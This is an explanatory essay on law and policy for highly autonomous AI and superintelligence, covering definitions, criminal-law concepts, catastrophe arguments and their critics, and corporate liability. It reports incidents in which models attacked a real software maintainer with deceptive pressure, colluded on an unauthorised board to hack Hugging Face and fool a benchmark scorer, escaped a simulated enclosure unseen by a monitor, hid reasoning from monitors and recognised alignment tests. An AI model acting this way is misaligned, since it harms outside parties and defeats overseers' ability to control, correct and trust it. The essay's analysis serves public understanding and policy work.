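# Highly autonomous AI and superintelligence in law and policy: the long-term risks and the case for early criminal and regulatory rules

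## What lawyers mean by autonomy, superintelligence and early regulation

Highly autonomous AI systems pursue goals over many steps in the world with little or no human direction. Some legal scholars, and more recently some legislators, think such systems could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that humans would then lose control of the system and be unable to correct, restrain or shut it down. They want rules in place before such a catastrophe because courts could do little afterwards. Their proposals range from reporting duties for AI companies to criminal penalties for researchers. Sceptics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that societies will have time to adapt to.

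### Autonomy is one thing, intelligence another

Writers on AI mostly use "autonomy" in a plainer sense than the everyday one of self-government or free will. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an AI agent (software that takes actions as well as producing text) to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For a report on the economic effects of generative AI, a user acting as operator would plan the research and call on the agent for occasional summaries, while a consultant would let the agent plan and carry out the work and would supply preferences when prompted. The model and its tools can be identical in both cases.

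A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developers make it ask permission before each action, while a simple one can have a lot. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

Real systems show the same split. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) scored several AI systems from zero to five on autonomy and, separately, on generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can handle. They gave Waymo's self-driving car a four for autonomy and a two for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, which acts only when prompted, got a two and a three. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, got a three and a one. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the three systems would be hard to put in a single order from less to more advanced.

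The two properties tend to rise together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an influential scheme in which systems reach higher levels of autonomy as they approach human-level generality. People also naturally hand more work to software that makes fewer mistakes, but they still decide whether to hand it over. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a governance scheme for organisations on this point. Managers first rate what an agent can do, then treat that rating as one consideration in deciding how much they will allow.

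The distinction matters to lawmakers because autonomy and intelligence call for rules at different stages. A regulator can limit the autonomy of a system already in use, for example by requiring a human to approve each bank transfer. A rule about intelligence has to apply to the laboratory, probably before the model exists. Autonomy is also more directly tied to control than intelligence is, since a system gains autonomy only as people supervise it less. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its behaviour is reliably aligned with human aims and its capabilities are significantly limited.

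### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Older legal papers call it human-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The best-known definition is in OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires both autonomy and high capability, so it excludes a brilliant system that needs approval for every step and an autonomous system with little ability. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), keeps the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not repeat the definition. He also discusses superintelligence and who will control it.

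Legal writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) uses the term for AI agents that "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities", which is very close to what OpenAI calls AGI. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in requiring an intellect that surpasses humans in almost all meaningful fields.

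*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a much higher bar. It defines an AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold fail this test because each excels in only one domain. A system that equalled human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

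The differences between these definitions matter more in a criminal statute than in a philosophical argument, because the definition could decide who goes to prison. The US bill to ban superintelligence therefore has its own definition.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building better AI systems, which then do the same. It is one of the routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues examine, and the one that could accelerate progress most sharply.

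As of December 2026, AI systems can do some things that few human experts could, but remain weak at others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models settled two open questions about black holes, produced complete, working designs for three electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in machine-checkable form in 30 hours. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel on its own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long their tasks take humans. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task they can complete had been doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*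 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an account of METR's November update, describes weaker results where judgement counts: METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. AI is also speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study that put progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the gain to AI's part in the research. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

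### Three kinds of law

Proposals for governing such systems draw on criminal law, civil liability and regulation. The three differ in who acts, when they act and what they can do.

| Kind of law | Who acts | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | A public prosecutor | After an offence, which may or may not have caused harm | Prison, fines, a criminal record |
| Civil liability | The injured person | Usually after harm; sometimes earlier, to ask a court to forbid a threatened wrong | Compensation, or a court order |
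| Regulation | A public agency | Before and during the activity | Refusal or loss of a licence, orders to stop, administrative fines |

Driving involves regulation, civil liability and criminal law. An agency tests drivers before licensing them and can later take the licence away. A cyclist injured by a driver can sue for medical costs and lost wages. A prosecutor can charge the driver with a crime without waiting for the cyclist to complain.

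The categories overlap. Driving without a licence breaches regulations and in many countries is also a crime, so criminal courts there enforce the regulator's rules. Much of the AI legislation in this debate applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A legislature can back the same duty on such a company with an administrative fine, a right to sue or a prison term.

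### The drunk driver, with and without a crash

Most crimes have two parts. The guilty act (*actus reus*) is the conduct that the law forbids, together with any result the crime requires. The guilty mind (*mens rea*) is the mental state that must go with it. Suppose two equally drunk people drive home from a bar. One hits and kills a cyclist. The other reaches home without hitting anyone, and the police stop her there.

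The first driver may have committed a result crime, which is complete only when a specified harm has occurred. The harm here is a death, and the prosecutor must prove that the driving caused it. How serious the charge is depends largely on the driver's state of mind. If he aimed at the cyclist, he acted with intent. If he drove knowing that he was drunk and might well hit somebody, he was reckless, because he knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. If he never noticed how drunk he was, but any sensible person would have, he was negligent.

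The second driver has hurt no one, and she has not committed an attempt, because that normally requires trying to bring the harm about. She has still committed an endangerment offence, a crime of creating a danger whether or not harm follows. German law has two versions. Section 315c of the Criminal Code applies when a drunk driver has put a particular person, or valuable property, in concrete danger; a near miss is enough. Section 316 applies to drunk driving even on an empty road. Section 316 is an example of early punishment, in which the legislature imposes criminal liability before there is any harm, attempt or concrete danger.

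If somebody had spiked her drinks and she felt sober, she would still be guilty in England of driving above the alcohol limit, because that offence does not depend on what she knew. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability without fault. It exists in civil law too. In Germany, the keeper of a car generally owes compensation to people it injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong.

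Criminal lawyers usually look to the protected interest and proportionality to justify punishing people who have harmed nobody. The protected interest is the good that a criminal provision exists to protect, which for drunk driving is mainly life and bodily safety. In *Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law*, Magata (2021), a law professor at Chuo University in Tokyo, suggests the "autonomous existence of humankind" as the interest behind a crime of dangerous AI research. Proportionality requires a restriction to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim.

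Drunk-driving laws pass that test easily, because a long record of crashes shows how alcohol affects drivers. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. A criminal rule against building it would come early in a stronger sense than section 316 does, because it would apply before anyone had seen the harm happen at all, not just before it happened in the particular case.

The driving example also shows a gap in existing law. If a driverless car replaces the drunk driver, there is no one at the wheel to be reckless. Kolt points out that negligence law refers to a reasonable *person* and most serious crimes to a guilty *mind*. Unlike companies, AI systems also lack legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties and to sue or be sued. For now, a court that wants to hold somebody responsible for what an AI system did must look for a human or a company behind it.

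### Who writes about this, and who pays

Worry about superintelligence is older than the legal literature on it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Lawyers began with more ordinary questions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White published a book-length legal theory of autonomous artificial agents in 2011, and Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey asked in 2019 what remedies a court could order against a robot. Meanwhile, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had given lawyers a detailed account of how humans might lose control of AI. J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel took up that problem in 2016, asking whether international law had a role to play. Magata took it up for criminal law in 2021, complaining that its legal side had received little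 discussion. Much more has been written since 2024, including an article in *Science* on regulating advanced artificial agents, work by Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor on deterring crimes by AI systems, and a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to give AI systems legal rights for the sake of human safety.

Law professors write most of this literature, and some of them also hold posts in computer science. Employees of AI companies contribute to related technical work. Genewein and most of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, as does Gabriel. Specialist institutes are also involved. Kolt, who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI, which presents *Superintelligence and Law* on its website. He discloses support from the Israel Science Foundation, a public funder, and from two philanthropies, the Survival and Flourishing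 Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Both philanthropies spend heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Their funding probably helps to explain why legal work on this danger has grown so quickly, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

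## How legal writers reason from autonomy to catastrophe

Magata's 2021 article presents a version of the argument in a one-paragraph scenario, and the criminal offence he goes on to propose depends on that scenario. The argument has the following steps.

1. AI development accelerates until systems reach human level.
2. These systems seek to preserve themselves and pursue purposes of their own.
3. They hide their growing abilities, so that humans think them harmless and do not interfere.
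4. They improve explosively and become superintelligent.
5. Humans can no longer control them.
6. Unless human prosperity is among its purposes, a superintelligence destroys or enslaves humankind, and nobody can undo it.

Magata concludes that the law must bind researchers before human-level AI arrives, because control becomes difficult soon afterwards. He expects readers to object that this danger is merely possible, and replies that a good outcome is also merely possible and that betting on it is irresponsible when the harm would be irreparable. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain things will go well, but it does not help a legislator judge how likely the bad outcome is or whether a criminal statute would make it less likely.

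### Borrowed premises and thin surveys

Magata takes most of this chain of reasoning from Bostrom and adds the criminal law himself. He cites two chapters of *Superintelligence* and a popular book by Byron Reese for the scenario. He also relies on Bostrom for the timing of regulation, the safety devices that developers should build in, and the fear that a ban would drive research underground.

Magata gives a weaker version of one of Bostrom's arguments. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because a system that is off cannot achieve its goal. Even a machine that only calculated digits of pi would have that reason, so the argument does not assume that machines will want to live as humans do. Magata writes instead that human-level AI will have demands for self-preservation "like humans". This claim is much easier to dismiss, since nobody has explained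 why software would share an animal's fear of death.

The survey evidence is thin. Magata reports that half of the experts in a survey expected human-level AI by 2040, but he does not name the survey. The figure probably comes from a poll that Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Fewer than a third of the people they invited replied. Magata also reports that 25% of engineers are pessimistic about the world after superintelligence, but his main source is a series of interviews that Alexander Kruel published in 2011, not a random sample of engineers. He names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates as experts who endorse the scenario, none of them an AI researcher. He also names some scientists who had similar fears, such as I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

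### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2021 Magata could cite only opinions about how fast AI would improve. METR has since measured part of the process in its assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, with effort equivalent to two to three full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was a capability score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

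METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The size of the effect is less certain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Most of the tasks also have clear right answers, while much of research does not.

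Even so, a doubling of overall progress implies a larger increase in algorithmic progress inside the laboratory. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two units to four requires algorithms to contribute three, three times as much as before. Other reasonable assumptions give a somewhat lower multiple, and Cotra uses a range of two to three.

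Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress varies with the square root of each. If compute for experiments follows its previous trend, speeding up progress two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, but she considers her figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

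This is not yet an intelligence explosion, which would require each improvement to speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it down. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" on that basis gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a bottleneck that appears only at five times the present speed would be hard to see now.

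Accelerated AI progress does not make today's models catastrophic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed.

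The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts on the same day. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so it provides little independent confirmation of that estimate. It is still better grounded than Magata's survey, because readers can see what would change the forecasters' minds.

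### Self-preservation, or just finishing the job

Experimenters have observed models resisting shutdown or replacement, mostly in scenarios built to provoke it. A real incident in July 2026 seems to have had a different cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used deception to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI (2026) reported in October that the attempt caused no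 real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation to find out why it happened. Models on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers added as many as sixteen pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. They then added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out attacking, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

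The model kept concluding, on bad grounds, that its target was simulated, and this conclusion always allowed it to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the model was probably biased towards completing the assigned task, though they cannot be sure without details of its training.

If they are right, Magata's second step assumes more than the argument needs. It would be enough to assume that capable systems sometimes exceed the limits people set when pursuing the tasks people give them. There is evidence for this weaker premise, and it changes what a safeguard must do, because the program against hostile behaviour that Magata would make compulsory might miss a system that isn't hostile.

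More than one model behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its output described its tool results as fabricated.

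### Hidden abilities

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 had much lower attack rates, but they were also much better at recognising tests of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as people intend. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or only better at spotting tests. This is close to what Magata feared, except that a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test will mislead its examiners even if it has no plan to deceive them.

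Developers also monitor models in use, typically by having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it does harm (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

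*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes a study in which GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A monitor cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. In another experiment, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six overall.

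These tests measured what the models could do when the researchers told them to escape or to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. The researchers had switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards for the tests. The study does not report how often models do these things unprompted in ordinary use. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The evidence therefore supports about half of Magata's third step. Models are getting better at concealment, but these tests give no sign that they are planning to use it against their makers.

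### Losing control for good

In the July incident, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour, so AISI never lost control in the sense that matters here. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during tests in which the models had been told they were offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

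The evidence on how quickly people notice such incidents is less reassuring. One of the four happened in January but came to light in August, after an earlier search by Anthropic had missed it. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the monitor Anthropic uses to review transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look permitted.

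No experiment can test the last step, that the harm would be irreversible, but it follows almost by definition once a system outthinks humans in every field, is beyond their control and has goals that conflict with theirs. The argument therefore depends mainly on the earlier steps, all of which must hold. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance. The number is only an illustration, but it shows how a series of plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that is more likely false than true. That does not settle the matter for a legislator, because governments prepare for far less likely disasters.

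### How law could lose its grip without an explosion

Magata's scenario depends on a moment when control is lost, but Kolt describes a slower process that may never include one. He begins with a start-up whose founder uses AI agents in place of staff. One agent collects market data from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms of use. Another writes forecasts for investors that may amount to fraud. In practice, such agents are *subjects* of law because they can obey or break it, even though they lack legal personhood. If an agent signs a contract to buy data, or demands a refund from the seller, it becomes a *consumer* of law.

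Agents are also becoming producers and enforcers of law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some US federal judges use it to research and draft opinions. Kolt expects agents to eventually help decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

Problems arise when the same systems have several of these roles. An agent that helps to write the rules for AI could write lenient ones. Anthropic already credits several Claude models as contributors to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. Most agents run on a handful of underlying models, so a single bias could affect both a statute and the judgment that interprets it. New rules might appear faster than people could learn them, or rest on reasoning they could not follow. Enforcement could also become too effective. If agents detected every minor offence, civil disobedience would be nearly impossible, and people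 who wanted to challenge a law in court might be punished before they could do so.

Kolt calls the end point legal disempowerment. Humans would still have courts and legislatures but would understand less and less of what those institutions did, and using law to steer AI would be circular if AI had shaped the law. Threatening AI agents with punishment might not help. Developers have little reason to build in sanctions that cost them money, it may be impossible to disable agents more capable than their overseers, and nobody knows whether such agents would care about being punished. Kolt also worries that giving AI systems rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, could make matters worse.

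Kolt supports all this with examples rather than measurements, and in each of his present-day examples a human asked for the draft and humans adopted it. Still, his route to disempowerment requires far less than Magata's. People only have to keep handing over legal work because the agents do it well. The AI does not have to want to survive, conceal anything or suddenly become much more intelligent. People could stop at any point, but each handover may seem too minor to refuse.

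Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, thinks the process is already under way. He takes the word "a-legal" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who uses it for conduct that the law cannot classify as either legal or illegal. When a company copies the internet to train a model, a court can rule on whether the copying was lawful. Veitch argues that what the trained system later does by itself is different, because no legal person made the decision. Applying legal norms to it would be like reading a criminal statute to a horse. His most concrete example is agents that run on blockchains, control their own funds and operate out of sight of any government.

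Companies reach this point legally, through what Veitch calls "venture legalism". They use the law to build powerful systems quickly for high returns, and the law can then no longer control those systems. He does not expect democracies to stop them, because democratic constitutions shield private economic power from voters. He thinks authoritarian states would fail too, because they govern through fear and loyalty, and software is capable of neither. The police cannot imprison an agent that can copy itself or move abroad.

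The horse is a poor choice of comparison, because the law deals with horses quite well by making their owners put up fences and pay for damage. As long as somebody trains an AI agent, hosts it or profits from it, a legislature can direct laws at that person or company. The a-legality argument is therefore a real difficulty for laws addressed to the AI itself, but a much smaller one for laws addressed to developers. Veitch is also pessimistic because companies can move between countries and governments depend on them as suppliers. These doubts about enforcement and political will are familiar from tax law and may prove correct. If so, they apply equally to Magata's trust in the "strong binding power of criminal law".

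### The case against the catastrophe argument

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of Magata's chain of reasoning. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

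They argue in part that rapid progress in a laboratory would reach the rest of the world gradually, leaving time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and adopting those products, and they say adoption is slow. Factory owners needed decades to benefit much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. Adoption is slower still in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

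The METR assessment reveals a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the delays that slow AI's adoption. A laboratory that uses its own models for research has no customers to persuade and no regulator to satisfy, so the usual delays hardly apply. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about what a superintelligence could do once it existed. Inside a company's data centre, it would still need money, machines or human helpers to overpower anybody, and they argue that intelligence alone does not confer that kind of power. People owe their own power largely to technology, which would include AI.

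They also think control is an ordinary engineering problem. Engineers already limit what software can access, install automatic cut-outs, and monitor systems for faults. They argue that a machine wouldn't get the chance to wreck the world by misunderstanding its instructions, because a system with so little common sense would already have failed at smaller jobs, and nobody would have put it in charge of anything important.

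Mythos 5 is an awkward case for that argument because its good judgement in answering questions did not carry over into its conduct. When asked, it could identify that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. Kolt adds that people have been less choosy than the argument assumes: two computer scientists predicted in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible means of making them safe, and this has not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AISI had deliberately loosened the controls, and that its staff stopped the incident quickly and tightened security afterwards, much as airlines do after a near miss. This seems an accurate description of the incident, but learning from near misses works only if someone is still able to learn after the first serious failure.

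The same issue divides the two sides on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to guide governments. They recommend resilience, meaning measures such as better cyber defence that help society absorb many kinds of shock. They oppose restricting who may build advanced AI, arguing that this would concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile. Magata would reply that no society can absorb its own destruction. Resilience is not enough for anyone who accepts even a modest chance of irreversible loss, but people who think that chance cannot be estimated at all will consider it a poor reason to send researchers to prison.

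In *AI and the Falling Sky* (2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and four colleagues make a different objection, which is that considering the risk of human extinction from AI in isolation draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. The title alludes to an old story about mistaken panic. In the Buddhist version, which they tell, a hare is hit by a falling fruit, concludes that the world is ending and starts a stampede. They do not claim, however, that AI could never cause human extinction.

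The objection that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's present harms can be partly tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislators may be different, since they have time to pass only so many bills. For them, the objection is strongest against laws that would do nothing unless superintelligence arrived, and weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which would be useful either way.

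### What each legal instrument assumes

Lawmakers can support some of the proposals based on Magata's argument without accepting every step of it. Several assume only that AI systems act with little supervision and sometimes do serious damage, which the incidents of 2026 have shown. Others make sense only if superintelligence is possible and would escape control.

| Instrument | What has to be true for it to make sense |
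|---|---|
| Corporate crimes | AI systems cause serious harm while no employee has a guilty mind |
| Laws addressed to the AI itself | AI systems act on their own and respond to rules, rights or penalties |
| Crimes of dangerous development | Human-level AI would soon escape control, and lawmakers can identify the research that leads there |
| A ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence is achievable, and no available safeguard would keep it under control |
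| Civil liability | AI systems cause harm, and somebody survives to sue and somebody to pay |
| Disclosure, audits and licences | Developers know about dangers that outsiders cannot see |
| Treaties and international crimes | The harm crosses borders, or one unregulated country is enough to cause it |

Superintelligence would strengthen the case for some of these instruments and make others ineffective. A company that fears a ruinous lawsuit has a reason to be careful, but a court cannot compensate anyone after human extinction. Laws addressed to the AI itself are similarly limited because humans must be able to enforce them, so Chesterman's question of whether AI systems should have legal personhood matters most while humans still can.

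The instruments also differ in how soon they must be passed. Corporate crimes and reporting duties apply to systems already in use, so passing them late would still bring some benefit. A crime of dangerous development has to be in force before the research succeeds. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a parliament would have to pass such a law within about a year.

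## Holding companies criminally responsible for what their AI does

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but it is doubtful whether OpenAI committed any. Some legal writers have therefore proposed new ways to convict companies for what their AI systems do.

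### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the agents without safeguards that it applies to its public products, but tried to keep them off the internet. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

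Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. They misunderstood the scorer, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

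Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in anyway, though a few refused. Between July 10 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

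Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, as the legal news site Above the Law reports, contacted law enforcement. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. It then paused part of the training of its newest models and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run.

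Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI but formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer-protection laws, and 15 states demanded records and tighter controls. State AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion.

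### Which elements of a computer crime fail

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its basic offences is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

| Element | Did the July intrusion meet it? |
|---|---|
| A person commits the act | No. The agents did it, and an AI system is not a legal person |
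| Access to a protected computer without authorisation | Yes |
| Information obtained | Yes |
| Intent to gain that access | Not on the part of any known employee |

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the American firm Ballard Spahr, suggest that prosecutors could get around the missing intent by using a provision of the same Act that covers damage caused recklessly. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI took a known and unjustified risk when it told highly capable models to exploit software flaws, with safeguards off and a link to the outside world.

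The wording of the provision makes this difficult because the unauthorised access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the resulting damage. OpenAI intended to run a test and tried, inadequately, to keep the agents inside it.

Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 another court allowed a civil claim to proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a customer's car. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for damage that nobody wanted. But neither defendant was trying to contain the software. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to the car.

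Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instructs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. That makes prosecutions more likely in general, but a president cannot remove any of the elements that prosecutors must prove for a criminal offence.

English law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure unauthorised access. The law firm questions whether the Act covers a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking. Another section of the Act covers people who are reckless about whether they impair a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

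### Finding a guilty mind for a company

A company has no mind, so courts normally attribute to it the mental state of somebody who works there. American federal courts apply a broad rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which a company is guilty of a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts also add together what different employees knew. That could help a prosecutor prove that OpenAI knew of a danger, since different teams had seen different warning signs, but it would not prove that anybody at the company intended a break-in.

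After the House of Lords decided *Tesco v Nattrass* in 1971, English courts generally attributed a crime to a company only if someone who was its "directing mind and will" had committed it. In practice this usually meant the board, so large companies with many layers of management were very hard to convict.

Parliament has since widened the rule. According to Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a company now commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the company or a substantial part of it. The rule covers computer misuse, and good preventive procedures are no defence. It came into force on June 29, 2026, less than two weeks before the intrusion.

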